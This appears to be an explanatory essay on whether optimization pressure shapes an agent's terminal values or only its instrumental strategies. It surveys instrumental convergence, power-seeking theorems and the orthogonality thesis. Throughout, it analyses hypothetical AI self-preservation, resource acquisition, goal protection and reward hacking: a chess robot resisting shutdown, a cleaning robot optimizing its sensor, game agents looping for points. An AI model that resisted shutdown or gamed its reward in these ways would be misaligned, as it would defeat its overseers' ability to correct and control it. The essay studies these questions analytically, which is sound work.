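# Does shared optimization pressure shape terminal values or only instrumental strategies?

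## What is the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means?

People want some things for their own sake and others only for what they bring. Suppose two people work equally hard for money, a breadwinner who wants it to buy food and a miser who wants the money itself. As long as shops accept cash, the two may work the same hours and make the same deals, and nobody could tell them apart by how they work. If the currency then collapses and money no longer buys food, the breadwinner will leave to find another way to eat, while the miser will keep earning money.

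Money is a terminal value for a miser, who wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental value for a breadwinner, who wants it to support a family. A terminal value is also called a final goal, intrinsic desire or ultimate desire. "Value" here means what an agent in fact wants, whether or not the agent should want it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a hedonist may take happiness as the terminal goal, while a deontologist, who grounds ethics in duty, may take obedience to a moral law. Their disagreement is largely about what people should ultimately aim at, and a psychologist could find out what the miser wants without taking a side in it.

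Optimization pressure is a process that keeps or strengthens whatever scores well on some measure. Natural selection is one example, and so is the training of a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI. Agents under the same pressure often come to behave alike. But the miser and the breadwinner also behaved alike for years while wanting different things. So the distinction matters when we ask whether the pressure that makes agents act alike also determines what they want for its own sake, or only the means they use.

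### Taking the belief away

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, distinguishes instrumental from terminal desires by their causes. In practical reasoning, a desire and a belief together produce or sustain another desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best one is at the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire can combine with another belief to produce another desire, and so on until the person wants to do something simple, like standing up, and does it. Desires produced or sustained in this way are instrumental. The chain of desires cannot go back forever or form a circle, so it must start with a terminal desire, which no such reasoning produces or sustains.

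A test follows from the definition. Remove the belief that ties a desire to something further, and see whether the desire survives. Stich considers a parent who helps her child only because she believes she will feel bad otherwise. Take away that belief and the system "simply crashes": she helps, if at all, by accident. (Whether real parents work this way is a dispute in its own right.)

The test works only if the person stops believing that money can buy bread, since a breadwinner who has not heard about the collapse will keep going to work. They must also lose every other belief that gives them a reason to earn money. Someone who keeps earning after the bread runs out may still want money to pay the rent.

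Many desires are both intrinsic and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If he stopped believing he would lose sleep, his desire would presumably weaken a little but remain. The same entry describes a desire that only looks instrumental. A man who wants to be tolerant also wants not to yell at a drunk under his window, because keeping quiet is part of being tolerant rather than a way to become tolerant later. Philosophers call this a realizer desire. It would also disappear if he stopped believing that keeping quiet was part of being tolerant, so a test for instrumental desires has to change only beliefs about what leads to what, not beliefs about what counts as what.

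Stich points out that some mental states function as beliefs in reasoning but barely respond to evidence. He mentions the grammatical rules that speakers follow without being able to state them, and the innate assumptions about physical objects that, according to some psychologists, still influence adults who have learned better. Suppose the breadwinner's link between money and food were just as resistant to evidence. She would crave banknotes long after the collapse, and an observer would take her for a miser, although the craving still depended on her wanting food. Stich thinks it is natural to call such a desire instrumental. The test can therefore show that a desire was instrumental, if it vanishes with the belief, but a desire that survives may be terminal or may depend on a link that nobody has managed to break. An experimenter could then satisfy the breadwinner's hunger permanently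 and see whether the craving for banknotes also disappears.

The phrase "produce or sustain" also leaves a case open. Perhaps the miser was once a breadwinner who saved for sensible reasons and later forgot them. Reasoning produced his desire for money but no longer sustains it. To ask whether means can turn into ends, we have to classify a desire by what sustains it now. Otherwise, nobody could come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means.

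### Selection targets, ends and means

Natural selection keeps or discards traits according to reproductive success, which is its selection target. A hungry wolf wants food for its own sake, so food is a terminal value for the wolf (or relief from hunger is, if hedonists are right about wolves). The wolf hunts to get food, so hunting is an instrumental strategy. People often confuse the three.

A desire is instrumental only if the agent believes that satisfying it will serve some further end. Wolves don't need any belief about how eating affects the number of their descendants, and without one, their desire for food is not instrumental to reproduction, however useful it has been to the species. People often mistakenly infer that wolves want food for the sake of reproducing from the fact that hunger exists because it helps them reproduce.

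Altruism means different things in biology and psychology. Stich explains that, for a biologist, an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own fitness and raises another's, so even a plant can be altruistic. Psychological altruism requires an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. A mother who wants her child to thrive for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist but typically not a biological one, because her care helps spread her own genes.

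Biologists and philosophers use "ultimate" differently. For biologists, the "ultimate cause" of a behaviour is its evolutionary history, the reason ancestors with that behaviour left more offspring, and the "proximate cause" is the mechanism that produces it in the animal today. A philosopher's "ultimate desire" is part of that mechanism, so biologists would call it proximate. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose argument about parental care Stich criticizes, accordingly use "proximate mechanism" for a set of motives that includes an ultimate concern for the child.

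Other writers use "terminal" for the target of selection. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes self-persistence (surviving long enough to replicate) as the terminal goal of a biological agent, and lists regulating temperature and acidity among the instrumental goals that serve it. This works as an account of what evolution favours in a bacterium, but it provides no information about wants, because it would apply equally to a bacterium that had no desires.

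The same three levels apply to a program. Suppose engineers train one to steer a cleaning robot, adjusting it to raise a score that goes up for every minute a sensor reads "clean". The score is the selection target. The program's strategies include vacuuming under the table and returning to the charger in time. What the program wants, if it wants anything, might be a clean floor, a clean reading, a high score, or something else that happened to accompany all of these during training. The robot behaves the same way in the training rooms whichever of these the program wants, but the difference may show if someone puts tape over the sensor. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that two AI systems can act almost identically in training and produce very different results in use because their motives differ.

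### Reward

In psychology a reward, or reinforcer, is a stimulus that makes a behaviour more frequent, longer or more intense. Primary rewards need no learning. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* explains that an animal will work for a sweet taste from the first time it meets one. The sight of a food becomes a secondary reward once it has regularly preceded the flavour, and money is another standard example. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* reports that anticipating primary and secondary rewards engages overlapping tissue in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, with additional activity elsewhere that is specific to each kind.

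Whether a reward is primary or secondary depends on how it first came to motivate someone, not on whether they now want it as an end or a means, so the two distinctions match poorly. A hockey fan, for example, may want his team to win for no further reason, even though he wasn't born wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism describes the view of philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz that learning from reward can produce ultimate desires, including desires for another person's good.

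The two distinctions are hard to match up in dog training. A trainer clicks whenever she gives the dog food, and the click becomes a secondary reward. According to *An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm*, the click can keep motivating the dog after the trainer stops pairing it with food. The dog may still expect food, in which case the click should motivate it less as the food repeatedly fails to come, or it may now like the click itself. Both explanations are consistent with the click still working for a few sessions without food.

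In computing, reward is a number attached to each state of the world, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use it to put the whole distinction into symbols. Let r(s) be the reward that a person gets from being in state s. This function expresses her ends. The value of a state, V(s), is the reward she can expect from that state onward if she acts as well as possible, counted relative to r̄, the best long-run average she can achieve:

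V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r(Sₜ) − r̄) | S₀ = s ], as γ approaches 1

E is the expected amount, Sₜ is the state at time t, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards very slightly. A mere means is a state with low reward whose value is high because it leads to something good.

Choices alone do not show whether someone wants a thing for its own sake or as a means. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will keep serving her vegetables when she would prefer a healthier ice cream. A standard method for inferring rewards from choices gets such cases systematically wrong because it assumes that people choose whichever short stretch of events contains more reward. If people also weigh where each stretch leaves them, then, given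 enough comparisons of single steps, the method recovers V plus a constant instead of the reward r, and so treats every means as an end.

The paper uses a world with three states to show how much harm this can do. In the common state, nothing good or bad happens, and attempts to leave rarely succeed. An agent that does leave enters an intermediate state, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can reach a prize, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose someone mistakenly credits the intermediate state with a twentieth of the prize. Under the mistaken score, staying in that state earns 5 per step, while going round earns about 1.03. An agent that maximizes the mistaken score will stay there forever,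 losing 1 per step under the true score, which is the worst average possible in this world.

The proof covers only this small world. The authors expect the same problem wherever the goal is hard to return to and the means is easy to stay in. Elsewhere the harm may be slight. Engineers often reward means on purpose, because frequent small rewards speed up learning.

### What shared pressure might fix

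Shared task constraints are features of a problem that every successful solver faces, whatever it is made of. For instance, anything that moves uses energy and has to replace it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, air, temperature, injury and predators, since it evolved, as we did. He argues that an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about any of them.

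Agents can meet the same constraint, such as the need for energy, with different wants. An animal may want food for its own sake. A robot may want to recharge only because it believes a flat battery would end its other projects. A plant grows towards the light and presumably wants nothing. So two agents that pursue the same thing may have different ends.

Optimization pressure may determine only agents' means. Selection acts on what agents do, so all ends that produce the right behaviour pass equally well. Bostrom states two theses that point this way. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different ends will pursue many of the same means. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any end.

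Optimization pressure may also determine some of what agents want for its own sake. Hunger is the obvious candidate, and Bostrom's aliens would be another if they wanted food and air for their own sake. On this view, a task is sometimes so constant, and failing at it so harmful, that selection favours agents that want it done for its own sake.

Optimization pressure may turn means into ends in some circumstances and leave them as means in others, perhaps depending on how reliable a cue is. According to *An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm*, different animals have different primary rewards, depending on which cues were most reliably associated with adaptive outcomes. Where a cue is unreliable, an animal might do better to learn what the cue predicts.

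Finally, real agents may be too untidy for the question to have one answer. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire covers theories that identify it with a disposition to act, a disposition to feel pleasure, or a role in driving learning. Interpretationists treat desires as states of the whole organism, attributed because they make the best sense of its behaviour. If they are right, there may be no inner belief whose removal would show whether something is wanted for its own sake. Stich's stubborn belief-like states create a similar difficulty even if desires are separate inner causes. The miser and the breadwinner would still respond differently when the currency collapsed, but whether many other wants were ends would be a matter of degree or depend on which theory of desire one accepts.

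## Why would agents with different ends adopt the same means?

A miser, a breadwinner and someone saving up for a telescope all want money. Money serves so many purposes that we can predict most people will want some without knowing what they will spend it on. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this kind of reasoning to machines, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers act to prevent it.

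### The chess robot

Omohundro's standard example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess and win. He assumes only that the robot picks whatever actions are most likely to achieve that goal, however it works inside. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would help it play better, so it will try to get more, and it has no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Searching through moves faster would improve every later game, so it will try to rewrite its own program.

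A chess-playing robot that rewrites its own program risks changing its goals by mistake. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines someone trying to make the robot value checkers as well. The robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to work out exactly what their goals are, write them down and protect them.

Omohundro also expects these agents to become more consistent in their preferences. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could travel in circles forever, spending time and money without ending up better off by her own standards. Competitors in a market or in nature can exploit such weaknesses, and a machine that can inspect itself would have reason to remove them before competitors exploited them. Omohundro thinks the result would be an expected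 utility maximizer, an agent that acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom generalized the idea in his instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five means that would serve a wide range of goals: self-preservation, goal preservation, better cognition, better technology, and more resources. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

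An agent with goals for the future can usually do more to achieve them if it still exists then, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping the same goals may matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears if the others have the same goals. But if the copies' goals change, there may be no agent left to pursue the original ones.

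Better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions, but they take time and effort, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need them. Bostrom's example of an animal with less need for reasoning is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, although the agent has to develop it and learn to use it.

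Resources such as matter and energy can serve almost any goal, perhaps even a very modest one. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck its count, as long as it had no better use for those resources. But the agent may not gather more resources if doing so takes a lot of effort or if rivals have already taken them.

Bostrom and Omohundro both describe exceptions to goal preservation, in which an agent has reason to change its terminal values. Suppose an agent would benefit from a deal, but nobody trusts it to keep its word. If others can inspect its goals, it could gain their trust by making promise-keeping one of its terminal values. Omohundro describes a similar case, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent might deter attackers by coming to value revenge for its own sake, even when revenge sets back its other goals, and letting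 them see that it does. In both cases the agent acquires a new end because having that end is useful. Agents with very different goals could have the same reason to do this, so they might come to share an end and not only a means. But this only works if others can check what the agent really wants, because otherwise pretending would work just as well.

### Counting preferences

"A wide range of goals" is vague, but we can count goals in a small example. Suppose a traveller must choose between two trains and cannot turn back. One goes straight to town A, and the other goes to a junction where she can change for B or C. We don't know which town she likes best, so we treat all six possible rankings of the three towns as equally likely. A comes first in two of them, and B or C comes first in the other four. The train to the junction is therefore her best choice in two cases out of three, even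 if she doesn't care about the junction itself.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version. They work with Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of where each action leads. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward over time as possible. They define the power an agent has in a state s as follows:

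POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

As before, the reward function R gives each state its reward, and γ discounts later rewards. V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose each town's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the traveller stays in whichever town she reaches. Her power in A is then 1/2, the average value of one such number. At the junction it is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers, because she can choose the better of two towns.

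A claim about "most" goals would be weak if it depended on this way of drawing rewards. Turner and colleagues instead start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. They count an action as optimal for most reward functions if, for any starting set of numbers, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. If the numbers are 10, 5 and 0, for example, four of the six reassignments favour the junction.

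The proof starts with any assignment that makes A the best town. Exchanging the numbers of A and B makes B the best, so the traveller should then go to the junction. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so the junction is the right choice in at least as many assignments as A, even before counting those that make C the best town. The same argument works in larger environments if the agent's options after one action include a copy of all its options after the other.

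Few environments are this symmetrical, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Their more widely applicable result covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent considers only the states it could remain in and the loops it could keep repeating. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, whereas staying on usually gives it many other places to end up, so for most reward functions an optimal agent avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of long-run patterns by staying alive, but only one by letting a ghost catch it. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping the ghost, although most of them look nothing like the game's score.

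These results assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and perfectly optimal behaviour. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they see only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over but say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their count also weights every reassignment equally, but engineers choose rewards for a purpose, so some reassignments are much more likely than others. If nearly all the passengers in the station have relatives in A, the train to A will be full, which counting the six rankings equally would not predict.

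Even when all rankings are equally likely, agents don't always choose the position with more power. Suppose a slow train takes a traveller to a hub, where she can go to A or continue to a junction that serves B and C. A fast train goes straight to the junction. The hub gives her access to all three towns, so her power there is 3/4, compared with 2/3 at the junction. But travellers whose first choice is B or C will take the fast train, so only one in three will go to the hub. Turner and colleagues use a case with the same numbers to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents tend to seek power.

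### Useful to have, worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference that if certain things would be useful to have, agents will probably pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, he says, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also argues that the usefulness of something and the likelihood that agents will pursue it may need separate treatment.

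Some people answer that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology with only minor drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is already assuming something about the agent's desires. If intelligence is compatible with almost any desire, as Bostrom believes, we aren't entitled to that assumption.

Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit by imagining an agent called Sia and assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out, representing how much she likes it. If she has n actions to choose from, he counts an action as convergent, in a weak sense, when she is more likely than 1 in n to choose it. In a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one keeps her alive or makes her rich.

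He does find three biases in other decisions. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that leads to one known world is as good or as bad as that world, while an action that could lead to many worlds has an average value somewhere in the middle. When there are many actions to choose from, the best is therefore more likely to be one with a predictable result. Second, Sia tends to keep her desires as they are, as Bostrom expected. Third, she tends to prefer actions that give her more choices later. The travel example shows why later choices matter, since two of the three complete plans begin with the train to the junction.

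Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. Even the bias towards having more choices can disappear. In replies to readers, Gallow says that an action that opens up many choices also tends to leave more to chance, so this bias conflicts with the bias against leaving things to chance, and he doesn't know which would be stronger in a given decision. The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

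Gallow suggests that critics should question how he distributes probabilities over desires, since the rest of his method is standard decision theory. This does seem to be the weak point. In his model, how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. But an agent that cares only about paperclips will be indifferent between any two worlds with equal numbers of paperclips. If most agents' desires follow patterns like this, the biases could be different, although Gallow could fairly ask which patterns we should expect.

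In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original thesis. He also imagines an expected utility maximizer with random utilities, but he assumes less about how they are drawn. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than any other to get a high utility, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

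Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. Suppose one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more. An agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the first position. If the extra options also let it shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, it is practically certain to choose the first position, and it would accept some risk to reach it.

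Survival fits this pattern if we idealize a little. A dead agent can only leave the world to run its course, whereas a living agent can do nothing and get the same result, or do something else. Gallow gives survival even odds in a single choice, but starts from a different assumption. In Gallow's model, each action can lead to worlds that the other cannot, while Tarsney assumes that living gives the agent everything that death would, and more. Tarsney's assumption fails for an agent that wants to be dead, since it can't get that by doing nothing.

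Gallow warns that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. If power means being able to pursue your goals without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney uses a different definition and replies that simple results can still be informative. His results show that agents will sometimes give up other things or take risks to gain power.

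Tarsney also shows that we often can't tell which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose a traveller can either rule out one of the three towns and let a coin decide between the other two, or name one town and have a 3/5 chance of going there and a 1/5 chance of going to each of the others. A town she likes is worth 1 to her, and a town she hates is worth 0. If she likes two of the towns, she should rule out the third, because she then gets 1, and naming a town would give her at most 4/5 on average. If she likes only one, she should name it, because she then gets 3/5 on average instead of 1/2. So we need to know how easily an agent is satisfied before we can predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict in every case which one such random agents are more likely to choose.

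Tarsney's results allow firmer predictions about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximizer would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or the attempt had serious downsides. Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up things like a quiet private life.

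### What the arguments take for granted

All these arguments begin with an agent that already has a goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces his case to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, you should try to stay on. The argument assumes this goal and doesn't explain why an agent would have it. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares this dependence on a goal to what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, in which some conditions are necessary only given a certain end.

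Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney ask what agents would do across a range of possible goals. They draw the goal at random because we don't know which one an agent has, and Tarsney says he isn't arguing that the goals of real AI systems will be random. Agents that adopt the same means can still have different ends, as the miser and the breadwinner did when they worked the same hours.

An agent might also want power for its own sake, and the instrumental convergence thesis neither rules this out nor makes it more likely. Because so many different goals would lead an agent to seek power, seeing it do so is weak evidence for any one of them. Likewise, a language model resisting shutdown in a test is weak evidence for any particular goal. Selection may well have made some agents want food or safety for their own sake, but showing this would require an argument about how agents acquire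 their ends.

Omohundro defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He calls the robot's drives "instrumental subgoals", but he also compares them to the drives of humans and animals. Readers who think of hunger will naturally misread him as arguing that every advanced AI would want to survive for its own sake, as a wolf wants food.

Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. People who file only to avoid trouble would stop if the tax office no longer required it.

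The two readings of "drive" lead to different predictions about the chess robot. Suppose the robot is given only one goal, that as much good chess as possible gets played, and its owner wants to replace it with a better player. If it values survival for its own sake, it will have a reason to resist, but if it wants to survive only for the sake of chess, it should help the owner shut it down.

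## Does the orthogonality thesis show that ends are arbitrary?

Many different ends lead agents to the same means, so we can often infer little about an agent's ends from its behaviour. We might infer more from its intelligence if a clever enough machine would give up chess or paperclips for something more worthwhile, but Bostrom rejects this idea. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A superintelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

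Bostrom writes "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis with "in principle", explaining in a footnote that it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may still be hard in practice.

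Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Someone can have this skill and still want very strange things. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that question, because the man could still be an excellent planner.

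Bostrom's thesis draws partly on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact without gaining a new end. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without forming those beliefs. Engineers might also build a problem solver that has nothing like beliefs or desires, and still be able to give it any goal.

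### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. He excludes these, along with goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what they were. He argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of other goals.

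Some designs make this easy. An expected utility maximizer could keep its utility function in a separate part of the program, and engineers could replace the function without changing the planning. Neural networks and people have no such separate part, so for them Armstrong starts from the variety of human goals, which includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If one person has ever had a goal, a human-level AI could have it too, since an exact digital copy of that person's brain would. Engineers could then push the goal further by rewarding a saintly program for ever more saintly behaviour, or by running societies of programs under different selection pressures.

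People also do almost anything as a means, from walking dogs to bombing villages, if someone pays or threatens them. Armstrong suggests building the threat into the machine. One part would measure progress towards some goal, and would punish or erase the other part, a human-level planner that wants to survive, whenever progress stalled. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that standard the whole machine has the goal. But the planner wants the goal only as a means to survive, and would stop working towards it if the threat disappeared. So this design shows that an intelligent system can pursue almost anything, but not that it can want almost anything for its own sake. Armstrong adds that a planner at all like a human would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages adopt their captors' aims, but this is a psychological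 claim that would need evidence.

Ends that vary at human-level intelligence might still converge above it. Armstrong considers the view that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a small set of goals. This would be true only if designers who knew about the effect and tried to prevent it failed every time. To question whether greater ability would change a system's goals, he repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

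He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the Oracle about each action open to it and choose the best one for its goal. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks superintelligent agents must share a few ends therefore has to explain why nobody could build an Oracle or use it in this way. The Oracle might need ends of its own, such as giving accurate answers, but the pair would still serve the human-level AI's goal unless the Oracle misled that AI.

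### Possible, easy and likely

A padlock with four dials has 10,000 possible codes, all about equally easy to set. A thief who knows the owner will still try her birthday first, because people don't pick codes at random.

We can ask the same questions about minds: whether any pairing of intelligence and ends is possible, whether all pairings are equally easy to build, and whether a given training process is equally likely to produce each of them. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom doesn't think all pairings are equally easy to build, since he expects an AI that counts sand to be easier than one with human-like values. Armstrong doesn't expect all pairings to be equally likely either. He points out that a particular team will build the first human-level AIs, using particular methods, and will probably aim for a narrow range of the possible goals. He thinks the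 thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want or do. If its designers are competent enough to give it a stable goal, we can look at the goal they intended. If they made it by copying a human brain in detail, it may have inherited that person's motives, although the copying or later changes could corrupt them. And if we know nothing about its ends, we can still expect it to pursue means that serve most ends. The first two methods would not work if an agent's ends had no connection with how it came to exist.

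Natural selection is also a reason to be cautious about concluding that ends are arbitrary. A wolf as clever as any other that wanted only to count pine needles is possible in Bostrom's sense, but it would starve, so we don't expect to find one. The orthogonality thesis is about whether ends depend on intelligence. Ends could be independent of intelligence and still depend heavily on optimization pressure.

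Armstrong's argument even relies on pressure shaping ends, since he proposes using rewards and selection to produce unusual goals. He says that anyone who thinks no efficient agent could have a certain goal must also think that no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent. If he is right, for almost any end there is some pressure that would lead to it. His argument leaves open whether the same pressure would lead to the same end each time it was applied.

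In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung finds a similar independence in reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a program by rewarding some results more than others. They can make a program very good at collecting almost any kind of reward, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because that collected points. Dung treats a goal as a pattern in what a system does, and in that sense the reward seems to determine the goal, whatever the program's skill. A program's ends would then depend very closely on its training. The cleaning robot example used a stricter sense of wanting, which separated the robot's score from what it wanted. In that sense, the reward is only the selection target, and the program might want something else that came with the reward.

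Dung leaves open whether every kind of reward could teach a program to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If only a few kinds could, any program with that ability would have been trained with one of them, which would indirectly limit its ends.

### Would better reasoning change an agent's ends?

Two mathematicians who start with different hunches can come to accept the same theorem. Similarly, if there are truths about what is worth wanting, intelligent agents might reach the same ends even if they started with nothing in common.

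Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) discusses this possibility and three other challenges. One is that some goals refer to themselves and so produce contradictions. Another, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that a goal may lose its meaning as an agent learns more about the physical world. An agent told to collect phlogiston, which early chemists thought burning things released, would not know what to do after learning modern chemistry. The last is that human motives are messy and don't fit the theory well. In a 2019 interview with Philosophical Disquisitions, *Haggstrom on AI motivations and risk*, he also discussed incoherent goals and problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals. He thinks the criticisms are far from conclusive but are reason enough to treat the theory's predictions as tentative.

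The challenge from moral truth works only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström (2021) calls these three assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Without the third, a machine whose only goal is to win at Go could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and do it anyway if that improved its chances of winning.

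Many philosophers accept parts of this package. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate or give reasons to act. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% accepted or leaned towards both views. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the share is probably not close to 41%.

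The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that a machine better than humans in every domain would also be better at ethics, and so would notice that paperclips aren't worth killing for. Häggström replies that a paperclip maximizer wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. So it would usually keep its goal, for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot.

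The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so must have had a different goal all along, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind. If the three assumptions about morality are true, perhaps no highly intelligent agent can. He is sceptical of those assumptions but gives them a probability above zero, so he considers the question open.

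Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. Strong internalists don't usually deny that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no motivation to do what she says people ought to do. They say that such a professor isn't making sincere moral judgements. They could likewise accept that a machine might call killing wrong and then kill everyone, and add only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Other internalists say that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

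A machine incapable of sincere moral judgement would plan just as well even if defenders of convergence denied that it was really superintelligent. Even if, as Bostrom allows, there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could lack the faculty for understanding them and still be perfect at working out means to its ends.

The philosopher Peter Railton's argument, which Dung also discusses, is more relevant to which ends are likely. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If so, training that produces general intelligence might normally produce moral ability as well. Dung answers that being able to tell right from wrong isn't the same as caring about it. That seems right, but how often the two go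 together depends on how minds develop, and showing that an amoral superintelligence is possible doesn't settle that.

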